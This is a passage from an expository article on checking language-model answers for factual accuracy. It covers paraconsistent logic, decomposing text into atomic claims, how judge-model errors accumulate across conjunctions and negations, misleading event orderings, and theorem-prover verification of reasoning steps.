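In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything. From A we can infer "A or B", and from "A or B" and "not A" we can infer B, whatever B is. If the model both verified and refuted one claim about aspirin, the program could derive any claim about any other drug. Allen and colleagues therefore use AC, a *paraconsistent* logic that goes back to Richard Angell, in which contradictions don't have this effect. Suppose the model both verified and refuted A, and only refuted B. Then "A or B" counts as verified because A does, and "not A" counts as verified because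 the model refuted A. But B does not count as verified, so the inference to B is invalid in AC.

The words "sound and complete" in the paper's title describe AC's proof system, which proves only valid inferences (soundness) and proves all of them (completeness). An inference is valid if its conclusion is verified whenever its premises are. Allen and colleagues show that the system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the basic values. The model's stored answers are one of the assignments the logic already allows, and anyone could produce any other by filling the store in advance, so the same inferences are valid as before.

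This proof requires the answers to be stable, but they need not be correct. A program that tossed coins and stored the results would also satisfy the theorem. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this and evaluate the quality of the answers separately. A checker built this way is not sound in the sense of never giving a wrong verdict.

That evaluation covered six models from 2024 and 2025 and two sets of 400 answers to factual questions. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers and is 1 for a perfect judge. On one set, the larger models scored 0.74 with two questions and 0.66 with a single true-or-false question. On the other set, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63. But the two-question method gave no verdict on about 41% of the answers, while the single question always produced one. Some of the improvement may come from skipping the hardest cases, and measuring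 how much would require comparing both methods on the same answers.

The results also depend heavily on the model. In one version of the test, OpenAI's models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers, while Anthropic's did so for 20%. A result of "conflicting evidence" may therefore reflect how a model responds to the two prompts more than it reflects the claim.

Allen and colleagues also tried the complete system on 228 statements about medicines, including general rules that they had deliberately made false, such as "no benzodiazepine is addictive". The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions between the statements and the model's answers, including one for each of the 25 opioids that were nonaddictive according to a false rule. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but AC kept each contradiction separate.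 The test shows that the system can expose false rules, but because the researchers planted the errors, it doesn't show how many the system would miss in a real collection.

### Splitting long answers into atomic claims

The medicine statements were already formulas, but to check ordinary prose, a program first has to find the atomic claims in it. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into short statements, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes several successors. SAFE (2024) rewrites the statements so that pronouns have clear referents. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as dates attached to them.

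A recent system by Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, processes each sentence as follows:

1. A model finds the part of the sentence that makes a checkable claim.
2. It rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone, a step called *decontextualization*.
3. It notes relations that the pieces have to preserve, such as cause or order in time.
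4. It splits the result into subclaims.
5. A search program retrieves passages for each subclaim, and a second model judges whether they support it.
6. The sentence counts as supported only if every subclaim does.

Step 6 is Tarski's clause for "and". FActScore instead computes the percentage of claims that are true, so a text with 19 true claims and one false one scores 95% even though their conjunction is false. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that the percentage also depends on how a program splits the text. A text with one true and one false claim scores 50%, but it scores 75% if the program splits the true claim into three.

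"Supported" means that a source agrees with the claim, and sources have gaps. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,485 articles about people, using GPT-4o-mini for most of the judgments. About 27% of the claims checked in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible cited sources. About 20% of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article. Many of these claims are probably true, since Wikipedia often cites books and paywalled articles that a program can't open. A checker that relies on sources with gaps will therefore reject some true claims, even if its model reads those sources perfectly.

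### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model misjudges 3% of atomic claims, each independently of the others. The checker accepts a true conjunction of 20 claims only if the model judges all 20 correctly, which has probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The generalization "Each of these 1,000 invoices has the right customer's name" amounts to a conjunction of 1,000 claims. Even if the model misjudges only 0.1% of atomic claims, the checker accepts this generalization, when it is true, with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that probability to reach 95%, the model could misjudge only about one claim in 19,500.

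False conjunctions rarely pass. If exactly one of 20 claims is false, the checker accepts the conjunction only if the model misjudges that claim and no other, which has a probability of about 1.7%. This might suggest that errors only make the checker too strict, but negation reverses the pattern:

| Sentence | The facts | Truth value | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All 20 claims are true" | All are true | True | 54% |
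| "All 20 claims are true" | One is false | False | 1.7% |
| "Not all 20 claims are true" | All are true | False | 46% |
| "Not all 20 claims are true" | One is false | True | 98.3% |

The checker wrongly rejects the negation in the same 1.7% of cases in which it wrongly accepts the conjunction, and its frequent wrong rejections of the conjunction become wrong acceptances of the negation. Statements that something exists have the same problem. If none of 1,000 log entries records an intrusion, a model with an error rate of 0.1% will lead the checker to accept "at least one entry records an intrusion" about 63% of the time.

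Using a cautious model doesn't solve this. Suppose such a model accepts only 0.1% of false claims but rejects 6% of true ones. When A is true, a checker that asks only about A will accept "not A" 6% of the time. The two-question method does better here because it doesn't treat a failure to verify A as a refutation of A.

In practice, errors are correlated, since a model that is wrong about a topic tends to be wrong about several claims at once. Suppose the 20 claims cover four topics, with five claims each, and the model gets all the claims on a topic right or all of them wrong. With the same 3% error rate, the checker accepts a true conjunction with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Depending on the correlation, this probability can range from 40%, if no two errors occur together, to 97%, if they always do.

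Correlated errors make some false texts much more likely to pass. Suppose five of the 20 claims are false. If errors are independent, the checker accepts the conjunction about once in 65 million cases. If all five claims repeat the same popular misconception, which the model either shares or doesn't, the checker accepts the conjunction in 1.9% of cases.

Correlated errors also make a majority vote less effective. If three independent models each misjudge 3% of claims, the majority is wrong on only 0.26%, and a true conjunction of 20 claims passes about 95% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure remains 54%. Asking one model several times, as Allen and colleagues do, removes random errors but not those it makes consistently.

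One reason to split a text into fewer subclaims is that each subclaim adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true text. On the texts that Magomere and colleagues used, FActScore's method produced 22.92 subclaims on average and theirs produced 8.14. With an error rate of 3% per subclaim, a true text passes about 50% of the time when split into 23 subclaims and about 78% when split into 8. The comparison is rough, because longer subclaims may be harder to judge, but Magomere and colleagues' method did perform better, with a macro-F1 of 72% against 66%.

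### What the pieces leave out

These calculations assume that the pieces together mean the same as the original text. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give an example where they don't. A sentence about Albert Einstein reports his 1905 publication on special relativity and his 1921 Nobel Prize, and a program splits it at the word "and". The second piece begins with "He", so it doesn't identify who received the prize when a model is given that piece alone. A fixed rule can put the name back. Tran and colleagues also let a model repair its own pieces, but only once per sentence, because fixing one piece can create a new compound claim elsewhere.

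A splitting model can also hide an error by correcting it. In Huang's example, a text gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting model writes the right date instead, the judge correctly accepts the piece, and nobody notices that the text was wrong.

A harder question is how much context each piece should keep. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with this sentence:

> As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments.

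A judge may reject the piece "France has a population of 64.5 million" because of a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments. A piece that keeps the year and the territory is no longer atomic, and a wrong year makes the whole piece false without showing where the mistake is.

The TriQua system keeps the core claim and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as *qualifiers*. The judge sees all three together and marks which are wrong. A sentence with only the year wrong loses one of three points, which helps locate the mistake, although the sentence as a whole is still false. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human ratings.

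On short claims that came with their evidence, judging each claim whole worked best. With the largest model Liu and colleagues tried on this task, this method had an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, which splits claims into pieces. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. They attribute most of the gap to true claims that TriQua rejected because the model had rejected one piece. Such errors are expected, since each added piece gives the model another chance to reject a true claim. But in a sample of 50 errors, faulty or ambiguous labels in the benchmark were also a main cause.

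Sources sometimes support each part of a claim without supporting the whole claim. Suppose one article reports that a minister visited Lyon in 2019, and another that she opened a hospital in Paris in 2021. If a program checks "the minister opened a hospital in Lyon in 2021" by checking who, what, where and when separately, it finds something relevant for each part. As with Jones and his toast, different events can make the parts true, but Davidson's formula for the whole sentence requires a single event. Applying Tarski's clauses prevents this mistake, because we remove the quantifier over events first and then check every property for the same event.

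Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how much accuracy is lost when claims are split by fixed questions of this kind. In the worst case, a model's accuracy on a standard fact-checking benchmark fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. They then had the model compare the extracted passages with the *full* claim and revise its verdict, which raised accuracy to 78.7%. Splitting reduced accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and this revision step recovered about 53% of the loss. The models were small, with at most nine billion parameters. The revision step also partly abandons the recursion, because the final verdict no longer follows from the verdicts on the parts.

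A model that judges claims whole can also cite passages that don't support its verdicts, and accuracy figures don't show this. In one of Dey and Collomosse's tests without splitting, a model gave the right verdict on 67% of claims. But when it answered "supported", an automatic check found that the passage it cited implied the claim in only 30% of cases.

### True parts in a misleading order

A text can mislead even if every event in it happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which they happen in the shuffled order. In one original summary, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John.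 The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

The benchmark measures how often a method scores a correct summary higher than an altered one, and guessing would achieve 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o-mini compared the whole summary with the original source, reached 64.2%. Current models would probably do much better at comparing whole summaries. They would not help FActScore, because an altered summary can get a high score even when every verdict on its individual events is correct.

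In logic, "A and B" always has the same truth value as "B and A". In a story, "and" often means "and then", and a list of separate events omits that meaning. A checker can restore it by adding the claim "the violence came before the outing". Zheng and colleagues do roughly this in DoveScore, which multiplies the share of events that the source supports by the share of pairs of events in the right order. It reached 65.3% with GPT-4o-mini, about 15 points more than FActScore with the same model, but only one point more than reading the whole summary.

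Adding claims about order doesn't help with omissions. "Sales rose in March" may be true and still mislead if sales fell in every other month. Dey and Collomosse treat omitted context as a separate kind of failure that their method does not solve.

### Proving the steps that can be proved

Some of the claims in an answer follow from others, and for those a checker can use a theorem prover instead of a model's judgment. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, apply this to puzzles that give several premises in English and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain:

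1. A language model writes a chain of small steps, states which premises or earlier steps each one depends on, and gives its own verdict.
2. For each step, a model translates the step and its supports into first-order logic, and a theorem prover tries to derive the one from the other. The system keeps only the steps that the prover confirms.
3. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the confirmed steps. If the verdict was "true" or "false", the system keeps it.

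One faulty translation can ruin an attempt to formalize the whole puzzle at once, but with this method it usually affects only one step. Averaged over five models, the method answered 88.4% of the puzzles correctly on FOLIO, a benchmark written by experts, and 78.8% on the harder ProverQA. The best competing method reached 83.1% and 73.9%. Models often made correct steps but stopped too early and answered "uncertain", and the prover finished the argument. Across four benchmarks, it corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. Most of the gain remained when the prover used only the premises, so the confirmed steps accounted for a smaller part of it.

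The prover's guarantee applies only to the formulas it receives. Of the 52 wrong verdicts it produced, 41 came from translations that made the premises contradict each other, for example by misreading "either ... or". The prover uses ordinary logic, in which contradictory premises imply any conclusion. Canoğlu and Qara also do not certify the model's "true" and "false" verdicts. They tried letting the prover overturn these verdicts, but it changed only 10 to 15 of 2,500, and more of the changes introduced errors than corrected them.
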